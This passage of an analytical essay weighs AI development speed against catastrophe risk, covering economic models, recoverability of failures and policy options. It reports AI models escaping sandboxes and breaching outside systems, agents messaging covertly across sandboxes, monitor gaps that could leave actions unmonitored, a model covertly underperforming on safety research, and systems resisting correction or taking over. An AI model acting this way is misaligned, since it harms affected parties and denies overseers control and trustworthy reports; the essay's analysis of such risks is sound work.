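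This result depends on developers learning from early failures. If they learned nothing, the chance of extinction would be 89% at a yearly risk of 20%, 40% at 5% and 10% at 1%, so every improvement in safety would help. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people can learn from AI failures fast enough to keep up. If they are right, there is less reason to let small disasters happen for the sake of their lessons.

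The argument also assumes that all safety work is like chalk, which helps a climber up but doesn't slow her fall. Cappelen and colleagues concede that handles fixed to the rock would do both. Training a chatbot to follow instructions may resemble chalk, because it also makes the chatbot easier to sell and attracts money for stronger models. A system that shuts down a malfunctioning model is more like the handles.

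In any case, the argument does little to help defenders of variance. If the climber is certain to fall, a friend who can stop the climb should do so, and Cappelen and colleagues themselves mention bans on some AI research as a possible consequence.

### The urn of inventions and permanent control

In a 2019 paper, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones do both good and harm. So far nobody has drawn a black ball, an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. If anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, he argues, a few people among billions would probably have used one, and no government could have kept the materials away from them.

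AI Frontiers quotes Bostrom's conclusion that a general ability to deal with such inventions would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", which in some scenarios would have to be in place before the invention appears. He also recognised that such a system could help a tyranny entrench itself.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, made three objections to this approach in her 2025 essay for AI Frontiers. She thinks that if black balls exist, humanity is probably doomed anyway. People who focus on them tend to ignore how much harm their solutions would do if there were none. And many dangerous inventions may be dark grey, meaning the damage they do depends on the society that receives them. She sees the same preference for control in the assumption that the world is safer with fewer leading AI projects, ideally only one.

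Her first objection is the weakest, since even a small chance of stopping a black ball could be worth a great deal. For the second, suppose there is a 5% chance of drawing a black ball this century, and that surveillance would stop four out of five, reducing the chance of destruction to 1%. Surveillance would still raise the total chance of an unrecoverable loss if it had more than about a 4% chance of producing a permanent tyranny. Even a 0.1% chance each year would add up to about 9.5% over the century.

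Such a tyranny would be as unrecoverable as extinction. Ord calls it a "world in chains", and Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration* compares it to a never-ending Nineteen Eighty-Four. It is uncertain whether any regime could last for ever. A regime with a 1% chance of collapsing each year has an even chance of being gone within 69 years. Past tyrannies fell when they lost wars, when rulers died without strong successors, or when soldiers refused to fire on crowds. That record is less reassuring for a world government, which would have no foreign enemies and, with capable AI, might not need human soldiers.

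Verdon is therefore right to treat concentrated control of AI as a danger comparable to a catastrophic accident. But a monopoly can also arise without any safety rules, if one company or army gets far enough ahead of its rivals. Toner's essay warns that people could use advanced AI to seize and keep power, and that AI systems could take it for themselves. She thinks either outcome would end the open-ended experimentation that critics of AI safety want to protect. The fear of permanent domination is an equally good reason to oppose worldwide surveillance and to oppose letting the winner of an unregulated race keep everything.

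### How much extinction risk growth could justify

Several economists have tried to weigh the benefits lost to caution against the chance of extinction. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) begins with an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in each year of use. Americans typically value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of losing it therefore costs about 6% of annual consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so society should use the AI. If the yearly risk is 2%, the cost rises to 12%, and society should stop at once.

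People value life more as they get richer, so even at a 1% annual risk of extinction, society should eventually stop running the AI. How soon depends on the coefficient of risk aversion. With a coefficient of 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times as rich and accepting a one-third chance of extinction. With a coefficient of 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk has reached 4%.

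In a second model, the danger comes all at once when people start to use the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting.

| Risk aversion | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
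| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because there is a limit to how much anyone can enjoy it. Aaronson arrived at a similar risk by introspection, saying he would accept up to a 2% chance of catastrophe if everyone could then learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Longer lives justify much more risk, because the possible gain and the possible loss are both years of life.

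In Jones's model, giving future people more weight can favour either caution or haste, depending on whether AI reduces the death rate. With infinite consumption and a coefficient of 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't reduce the death rate. If AI halves it, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too.

The second result assumes that society must use the AI now or never. If people could wait until it was safer, later generations would still get their longer lives. Jones agrees that delay may be best while the risk can still fall. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, Houlden (2024) extended the model to include pauses and, after correcting a coding error in 2025, found that some pauses were worthwhile. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population.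 Anyone who thinks extinction is worse, because nobody would be left to recover, should accept less risk than the table shows.

### Whether faster growth lowers the total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask whether faster growth lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. They call the danger from existing technologies state risk and the danger from developing new ones transition risk. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), faster growth raises transition risk if doubling the pace of experiments more than doubles the danger per year.

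Suppose that at today's pace the world will spend 100 years in a dangerous period, with a 0.1% state risk each year, and that experiments add about half as much risk over the whole period. Suppose also that doubling the pace halves the length of the period but doubles the total risk from experiments. The chance of catastrophe is then 14% at today's pace and 20% at either half or four times that pace. It is lowest, at 13%, at about 1.4 times today's pace.

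Stopping completely would still be the worst choice, but the best pace may be slower than today's. If the state risk were only 0.01% a year, the safest pace would be a little less than half the current one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that the safest growth rate may well be high, but that alone doesn't show that the world should speed up.

They expect richer societies to sacrifice more for safety, in which case the yearly risk would rise at first and later fall as technology advances. The abstract of the 2024 version of their paper allows for exceptions if government policy is bad enough or if acceleration itself adds enough danger. In the 2020 version, Aschenbrenner wrote that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk grows quickly with the size of the economy and safety research yields less and less.

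Readers of an early version of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* raised two good objections in an online discussion. One reader doubted that yearly risk would stay constant if growth stopped for 1,000 years, because nobody would be inventing new dangers. Another pointed out that countries afraid of conquest may build dangerous weapons however rich they are. Both objections are especially relevant to AI, where much of the danger may come from systems that don't exist yet and several countries are racing to build them. The 2024 abstract also describes accelerating all sectors alike, whereas accelerating AI alone could put its development ahead of the safety work that is supposed to catch up with it.

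### Whose lives count

Bostrom's own work shows that the choice of whose lives count can reverse the answer. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that the nearby galaxies could support at least ten trillion human lives for every second that humanity delays settling them. He still concluded that anyone who wants as many good lives as possible should put safety before speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay wastes only a tiny part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, one percentage point of extinction risk loses as much on average as a delay of 10 million years.

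He made an exception for those who care only about people already alive. On that view, extinction mainly cuts short lives that would have ended within decades anyway, and a long delay means that nobody now alive will live to benefit from new technology, so those who hold it have to balance safety against speed.

Bostrom's 2026 paper works out the consequences of that view for superintelligence. If the initial chance of extinction is p, and safety work reduces it at a continuous yearly rate r, the wait that gives people now alive the most expected years of life is:

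(1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here ln is the natural logarithm, m₀ is today's yearly death rate of 2.5%, and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, about 0.07%. If the result is negative, the best wait is zero. The table applies the formula to several cases.

| Initial chance of extinction | AI risk falls by 1% a year | AI risk falls by 10% a year | AI risk falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
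| 20% | no wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | no wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

Each year of waiting results in the deaths of about 2.5% of the people now alive. If safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to about 19%. After that, the extra deaths outweigh the extra safety.

If what matters is humanity's survival over the very long run, ordinary deaths no longer count against waiting, because new generations replace the old. Only the risk of extinction from other causes still does. If that risk is 0.1% a year, the same reasoning gives a wait of 29 years instead of 8 months, and a risk at launch of about 0.9% instead of 19%. If it is 0.01% a year, the wait is 51 years. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed similar risks and was surprised to find that a risk of a few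 percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. He added that selfish actors would accept more risk.

Bostrom's other assumptions matter less. Giving less weight to distant years usually lengthens the wait, while expecting a much better quality of life shortens it. Old and sick people gain more from an early launch than young and healthy people do, although not all older people want one. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, calls accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom wrote in a reply on LessWrong that he would not defend counting only existing people as the correct view all things considered.

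Bostrom (2026) warns that a short pause in development might be extended repeatedly until it becomes a lasting ban. Such a ban could meet his definition of an existential catastrophe even if it killed nobody. But people can repeal an ordinary ban. To make one permanent, a government would need lasting control over everyone able to build the technology, and that control would be the worst part of the loss.

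Spending on safety can be worthwhile even if we count only people now alive. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, gives future generations no weight in his main calculation. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual output per head. In his main example, the chance of extinction over ten years is 1%, spending can remove at most half of that risk, and the best amount to spend is 15.8% of national income each year. If the risk is 0.5%, the best amount falls to 8.3%, and if the risk is low enough and spending does little to reduce it, the best amount is nothing.

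## Whether failures of advanced AI can be recovered from

Jones's figures for safety spending are based on a chance that AI kills everyone, but most AI failures are far less severe. A chatbot may invent a court case, or a driverless car may take a wrong turn. To tell which failures could be permanent, one can ask whether the harm spreads by itself, whether people notice it in time, whether they can withdraw its source, and whether people who can repair the damage remain.

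### From paused cars to systems that resist correction

On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Fortune reported that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country but kept carrying passengers on city streets. By the end of the month, according to Carscoops, the company had also issued two safety recalls, one of them for a fault it couldn't yet fix. A fault in these cars can kill people, but it can't spread beyond the fleet, and Waymo can take every car off the road.

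Cyberattacks by people using AI agents are harder to stop. An AI company can close an attacker's account, but some attackers use cheap open models that no company can switch off. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks using AI agents. It said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not of a new kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

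Recovery from a cyberattack depends on what the attack leaves intact. In 2017 the self-spreading malware NotPetya wiped most of the shipping company Maersk's network. One server in Ghana escaped because a power cut had taken it offline, and engineers used its data to rebuild the network in about ten days. They would have had much less to rebuild from if the attack had destroyed every backup and also cut off power and telephones.

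Nobody can recall a model once its weights, the numbers it learns in training, are public, because anyone who has them can run the model. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. Meta asked websites to remove them, but people had already made copies. If a million people had copies of a dangerous model and 99.9% of them deleted it, 1,000 people would still have it and could share it again.

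Defenders as well as attackers can use open models, and open models help prevent the concentration of power that Verdon fears. But a developer can't take weights back after publishing them, so waiting is most valuable when tests might soon reveal a serious danger.

A system that resists correction would try to stop its operators from changing it or turning it off. It might hide its behaviour, copy itself to other computers, or gain control of the people and machines needed to repair the damage. This is the only case in the table that could fail all four tests because of the system's own actions.

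| Failure | Spreads by itself? | Noticed in time? | Source withdrawn? | Able people remain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty driverless fleet | no | usually | yes | yes |
| Cyberattacks using AI agents | only if the code copies itself | sometimes late | partly | yes, so far |
| Dangerous published weights | no, but people copy them | perhaps only after misuse | no | depends on the misuse |
| System that resists correction | possibly | not if it hides | perhaps not | uncertain |

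Several incidents in 2026 shared some features with the last case. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's models escaped from a sandbox, a closed testing environment, and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, after the company mistakenly connected them to the internet. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, reports that a Meta model under development hacked a third party's system because a testing company had misconfigured the model's internet access.

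The losses were recoverable because people could stop these models and repair the systems the models had entered. The incidents show that models can cause harm outside a laboratory before anyone releases them, but not whether people could stop a more capable model that resisted being shut down.

### Why a million uses are not a million trials

If a million people each see a different doctor, the doctors' mistakes will mostly have different causes. If they all consult the same AI model, a flaw in its weights can affect everyone who asks the same kind of question. If each answer independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous, about 1,000 people will get dangerous advice. If there is instead a 1 in 1,000 chance that a single flaw makes every answer dangerous, either nobody or all one million people will get dangerous advice.

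Statisticians can estimate how many independent trials a set of related ones is worth. If n is the number of uses and r is the correlation between the outcomes of any two, the equivalent number is:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the outcomes of different uses have a correlation of only 0.01, a million uses provide about as much information about the average failure rate as 100 independent ones, and a billion provide hardly any more. An engineer who saw no failures in a million independent uses could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about 3 in a million. With only 100 independent uses, that upper limit would be about 3%.

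Ordinary software can already fail on millions of computers at once, in ways that withdrawing the faulty code does not fix. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers could no longer start properly, and staff had to repair them by hand. No one could have predicted the crash from the computers' years of normal operation, because the fault was in the new update.

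Developers can repair identical copies all together, which is an advantage. After one driverless car makes a mistake, engineers can correct the software in the whole fleet, whereas when a human driver makes a mistake, mostly only that driver learns from it. Developers can't do this for models whose weights have been published, because they don't control the copies.

Using models from different companies removes only some of the dependence. Hägele, Gema and colleagues, whose study of AI errors is discussed below, cite evidence that different models' errors become more alike as the models improve. This matters when one model monitors another. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of those actions get past both, but if their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% do.

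Separate copies can also influence each other. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI, says the company's staff noticed in May 2026 that agents working on independent tasks in different sandboxes were exchanging messages on an improvised message board. Anyone who counted those tasks as separate trials would have overestimated how much they had learned about safety.

Diversity helps most when a disaster requires many systems to fail together. If hospitals use ten unrelated diagnostic models, a flaw in one leaves the other nine working. But if any one system could cause ruin, each additional independent system adds another chance of it. Verdon's case for distributing control over AI is therefore strong when the danger is a monopoly or a shared fault, but weak when a single developer could cause the disaster.

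### Consistent and inconsistent errors

An error that a model makes every time will affect all its copies. An error that it makes only occasionally is less likely to do so, and its users can often correct it by asking again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of AI models' error was of each kind. They used the formula:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error. Variance here means the spread of one model's results when it repeats the same task, not the diversity of approaches Verdon means. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 7 has a squared error of 9, all from bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same average squared error, but all from variance, and the average of many of its answers would be close to 10.

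Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as the share of a model's error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

The experiments tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairing real software, and answering questions about how an AI would behave in situations such as being disconnected. The models generally attempted each question at least 30 times, with different random seeds.

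The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. Harder questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also split the attempts at each question at the median length. The longer attempts were much less consistent than the shorter ones but about as accurate.

Larger models were not always more consistent. In the Qwen3 family, errors on easy questions became more consistent as the models grew, while errors on the hardest questions tended to become less consistent, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the right goal faster than they learned to follow a long sequence of steps towards it.

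Averaging several of o4-mini's answers to a science question removed much of the inconsistency (variance) but left the consistent error (bias) unchanged. With 320 answers to each question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number averaged, up to the maximum of 32. If a model has an error of 10, of which 8 is variance and 2 is bias, averaging 32 answers cuts the variance to 0.25 and the total to 2.25. Voting among copies of the model cannot remove the bias that remains.

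Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, copies of a model would be less likely to work together towards the same bad goal. But the study only weakly supports relaxed policies, for several reasons.

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the errors from bias and variance both shrink. This happens, for example, if total error falls from 10 to 1 while the share from variance rises from 50% to 90%. The share also doesn't measure how often the model would do something irreparable. An industrial accident can also be a catastrophe, and one random action is enough to release a pathogen. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that actions in the real world often can't be reversed, which makes it impractical to average the results of 32 attempts.

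Their tasks also had clear targets, so the training goals probably matched what people wanted. They warn that if developers train a model towards a poorly specified goal, the consistent error from that goal could dominate as the other errors disappear. They therefore recommend more research on badly specified goals and on models that exploit loopholes in their training. A person can also pursue one aim by varied means, like a burglar who tries a different window every night. The study's measure of open-ended answers compares their text, so it doesn't always separate varied methods from varied goals.

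Finally, the commercial models in the study date from 2025, and much more capable ones have since replaced them. The result is good evidence that those models' errors in long tasks were often inconsistent, but it doesn't show what a system capable of taking over would do.

### The case that society will have time to adapt

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare it to electricity. Factories had to reorganise around electric power, so it took nearly 40 years after the first central power station for productivity to show the effect. They distinguish between new methods, the products that use them, and people's adoption of those products, and they expect that even a sudden advance in methods would take time to affect the economy.

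They argue that safety concerns slow adoption most where mistakes matter most. One of their examples is a tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which often meant that the doctor had already recognised the infection. Developers of driverless cars needed more than two decades to improve them through increasingly realistic trials. After automated trading contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, regulators added new circuit breakers that pause trading.

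These examples support the argument for variance, because each failure stayed small enough to study and slow adoption gave people time to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues harmful goals of its own, by far the most speculative risk they discuss, meaning that its true probability could be zero.

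*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that slow adoption is evidence only about institutions, not about the technology they are adopting. A technology can arrive gradually and still be unlike any before it. The essay also compares uncertainty about AI to uncertainty about nuclear war, which further measurement is unlikely to resolve, rather than to uncertainty about an asteroid's path, which astronomers can calculate.

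The incidents of July 2026 challenge Narayanan and Kapoor's view more directly. They expected risks to come mainly from deployment, when people put AI to use, rather than from development. But OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face during testing, so a hospital's caution about buying AI would have been no protection. Attackers also don't need to adopt AI slowly, because a criminal whose attack fails can usually try again, whereas a hospital that uses an unreliable tool may kill patients. In the terms used earlier, the attacker has a convex payoff, and other people bear the losses.

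Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) update this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative but still expect human and organisational change to limit its speed. They want a broad range of defences, of which aligning AI with human aims is only one, and describe resilience as the most neglected. They also call for evidence on whether AI could speed up its own development. This matters to their case because faster development would leave institutions less time to learn between generations of models.

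Resilience has a good record against the cyberattacks of autumn 2026, most of which ordinary security could have prevented. It would also limit what a misbehaving system could reach. But it depends on the people doing the repairs remaining in charge, and a system that resists correction might prevent that.

Verdon relies more on markets. He would hold deployers liable, and he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that independent auditors would naturally appear because customers would want proof that products were reliable. He compared the selection of useful AI systems to the domestication of wolves. When Fridman asked whether there was an argument for caution, Verdon replied that the market would be cautious, because nobody puts money into things that harm them. Fridman objected that buyers often lack good information and that some people act in bad faith. Verdon answered that this is why societies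 need freedom of speech and information.

Markets correct faults best when the buyer suffers from them. Hugging Face was the victim of an experiment inside OpenAI, and OpenAI's customers could still have been happy with its products. Liability can cover such cases, and a lawsuit is now testing it. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. The suit shows that a government can try to hold a developer liable for its experiments, but it's not yet known whether the threat of such suits makes developers careful enough.

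A company's liability is also limited to what the company is worth. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a 1% risk of doing $5 trillion of damage, and a safeguard costing $10 billion would remove the risk. The safeguard would save society $50 billion on average but the company only $5 billion, so a company that cared only about profit wouldn't buy it.

### Whether lessons from weak systems carry over

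Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think the usual process of learning from failure will stop working. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* divides AI development into the time before a system is strong enough to kill everyone and the time after. Engineers can learn from mistakes only in the time before, and what they learn has to work on the first attempt with a system that strong, because a mistake then would leave nobody to try again. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't bring back for repairs.

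Their argument requires only that the stronger system differ from weaker ones in some important way that tests on the weaker ones can't reveal. One such difference is the opportunity to resist its operators successfully. A weak system that tried would probably fail, so a system that would resist once it could win might behave well until then.

Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is dangerous. If a dangerous system would pass every test, as a safe one does, then 1,000 passes leave the estimate at 10%. If a dangerous system had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each test, 1,000 passes would lower the estimate to about 4%. More testing helps only to the extent that safe and dangerous systems behave differently in the tests.

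Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked on safety at OpenAI, doubts that there will be a single critical attempt. In an online discussion, he said he expected many bad outcomes well before any that caused extinction. If AI is on a path to catastrophe, he thinks the harm it causes will grow exponentially, as its capabilities do. People would then see the danger and could respond, though he accepts that they might not.

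Suppose the worst AI failure of the first year does $10 million of damage. If that figure grows tenfold each year, it reaches $10 trillion in the seventh year, after six smaller warnings. If it grows a hundredfold each year, it reaches that level in the fourth year, after three warnings.

In the same discussion, another participant answered that current safety methods reduce the probability of severe failures without limiting their size. If the sizes of failures follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1, each failure that breaks the previous record has a 10% chance of being more than ten times as large as the old record, and a 0.1% chance of being more than 1,000 times as large. With an exponent of 0.5, those chances rise to 32% and 3%. Smaller failures usually come first, as Barak expects, but the next one could still be much worse. The calculation assumes that these chances stay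 the same, though learning from each failure would lower them and building more powerful systems might raise them.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) provides evidence for both sides. It describes a model for long-running tasks that a limited group of staff used. The model failed in new ways, so the company paused access and used the failures to design better tests. This supports Barak, because staff found the problem early and learned from it. It also supports Yudkowsky and Soares, because tests designed for earlier systems had missed these failures.

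The breach of Hugging Face is less encouraging. According to Not For Private Gain, staff noticed the messages between agents in May, two months before the breach, but nobody understood their significance at the time. A warning is useful only if people recognise it and act on it in time. The group campaigns against OpenAI's conduct, so its account may emphasise the company's mistakes, but the breach shows that earlier lessons were not enough to prevent it.

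OpenAI has acknowledged that such lessons may not carry over easily. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that safety arguments for AI are difficult to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. Its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also argue that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if its abilities went far beyond what they can understand.

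Much of the disagreement is about how long AI systems will be strong enough to cause serious harm but too weak to prevent their own correction. If that period lasts ten years, developers may have dozens of failures to study. If it lasts six months and each investigation takes two months, they can learn from about three in succession. Yudkowsky and Soares would add that even dozens of lessons might not cover what changes once systems can prevent their own correction. Developers could partly test this by developing a safety method on one generation of models, predicting how well it will work on the next, and checking the prediction without adjusting the method. Repeated success would strengthen Barak's case, although the tests could never include a system able to take over.

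### A failure that OpenAI caught

On September 20, 2026, one of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access during training because of a configuration error. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the training run should then have stopped automatically but didn't. This left staff unsure whether they were supposed to stop it, and they did so by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

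OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it had already paused some training for two weeks over the summer to strengthen its research environments and monitoring. The September breach came after that work.

By the four tests, this was a recoverable failure. The model didn't spread, monitoring caught it, staff could turn it off, and nothing prevented them from repairing the system. OpenAI also learned from it. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, then fixed the previously unknown flaws the agents found. It has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

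The delay would matter more with a faster or more harmful system. Not For Private Gain says that the July attack involved more than 17,000 actions over a weekend. At that pace, an agent could take about 900 actions in two and a half hours. The September breach therefore shows only that people can recover from a slow response when the model does little damage in the meantime.

It also exposed errors in the company's safety argument. OpenAI had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. The monitoring worked, but the assumption about access was wrong, much as Ord and colleagues warned that the main danger may lie outside a safety calculation. Training had already penalised the behaviour but evidently hadn't prevented it, and OpenAI abandoned training of that model. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of OpenAI's *Managing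 frontier AI risk*, reports that the company had concluded from the July breach that sandboxes alone cannot control highly capable models.

People can't tell how many failures they have missed just by counting the ones they caught. They can estimate the number by having two teams search independently. If one team finds 50 incidents, the other finds 40, and 20 appear on both lists, there are probably about 100 in total, and the teams have missed about 30. If both teams tend to overlook the same kind of incident, the true total is higher.

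In October 2026, the outside evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes. In November, OpenAI reported that one of its models had covertly done worse work on some safety research, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed this. Nobody lost control of that model, but developers who use AI to help make its successors safe might discover such a fault only after relying on the AI's work.

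## AI policies judged by which outcomes they remove

Governments have to choose rules for AI before they know which of its failures people could repair. They can compare policies by asking which bad outcomes each one removes, which good outcomes it removes with them, and whether people can undo it if it proves mistaken. The best policies would remove only the bad outcomes. Waiting can also be useful, because a government or company may learn something that changes its decision.

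### The value of waiting

The forest owner in the earlier example gained by waiting for a survey. Economists call this gain quasi-option value, and Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that a simple comparison of averages can miss it. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, defines it as the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of committing now to either development or permanent preservation, whichever is higher.

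A company deciding whether to publish a model's weights faces a similar choice, since it can't take them back. Suppose publishing would bring 10 units of benefit a year for two years, but there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous and criminals will use it to do 80 units of damage in the second year. Publishing now is worth 20 − 16, or 4 units on average, and never publishing is worth nothing. If a year of testing would show whether the model is dangerous, the company could wait and publish the model only if it is safe. That is worth 0.8 × 10, or 8 units on average, so the value of waiting is 4 units more than publishing now.

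If the chance of danger were only 5%, publishing at once would be worth 16 units and waiting 9.5. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) quotes the original paper's warning that irreversibility reduces an action's benefits but doesn't by itself rule the action out.

The value of waiting also depends on how much people learn, because a pause in which nobody learns anything only postpones the benefits. In the first example, if the tests caught only half of dangerous models, waiting would be worth 1 unit, less than publishing at once. The tests would have to catch at least 71% of them to justify the delay.

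Even where waiting has value, other considerations may matter more. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified some additional conservation, but better estimates of the forests' value to the rest of the world justified a much larger increase.

### Whether people learn by waiting or by using AI

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) applies this reasoning to AI. In its model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, after which some sectors that have adopted it can't switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming. The best policy in the model is to adopt the technology gradually, leaving the sectors with the greatest potential for harm until last.

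In Acemoglu and Lensman's main example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is harmful. If it is, the disaster comes after 20 years on average, and half the sectors using it can't switch back. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8%, it should take almost 60. Faster improvement calls for slower adoption because they assume that more capable technology does more damage, and because a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. In the abstract of the published version (2024), they state the condition more carefully, requiring the damage to be both large and proportional to the technology's productivity.

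Faster improvement delays some sectors, but the first sector switches sooner. By their formula, it should switch after about 18 years in the slower case and about 9 in the faster one. Part of this wait comes from the assumption that the two technologies start out equally good, which leaves little to gain from switching early.

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) calls this "lab learning" and replies that some harms appear only once people use the technology. For example, tests before release may not show how a chatbot changes the way students work over several years.

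In Gans's model, the chance of discovering a harm in the first of two periods equals the share of possible uses that people have adopted. Suppose full use brings 1 unit of benefit in each period but does 4 units of damage if AI is harmful. The table shows how much use is best in the first period.

| Chance that AI is harmful | If nobody can learn | If people learn by use and can stop | If people learn by use but can't reduce it |
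|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | full | full | full |
| 20% | full | full | 67% |
| 28% | none | full | 43% |
| 35% | none | full | none |
| 45% | none | none | none |

If people can stop using AI later, a planner may choose full use even when expecting a loss in the first period, because the results will show whether to continue. If people can't reduce their use, an optimistic planner should limit it, while a slightly pessimistic one should still allow some use in order to learn.

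Fisher and Hanemann drew the same distinction in 1985. An oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out how much oil lies off the California coast, but biologists can study the medicinal uses of wild plants without clearing the forest. Fisher and Hanemann thought learning without development was often the more relevant case.

AI involves both kinds of learning, but Gans's argument doesn't extend to ruin. His planner discovers the harm and stops in the next period, which would be impossible if a trial killed everyone. Laboratory tests can also cause harm, as when OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face during testing.

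In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine the two kinds of learning in an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a developer may scale up a technology in each period and changes as evidence arrives. The cap restrains a reckless company but lets any company go slower if it learns of a danger. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or how far its interests differ from society's. Their model assumes that the regulator can observe the developer's progress. It also has only one developer, so it leaves out races between companies or countries.

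### Staged release and the ability to halt

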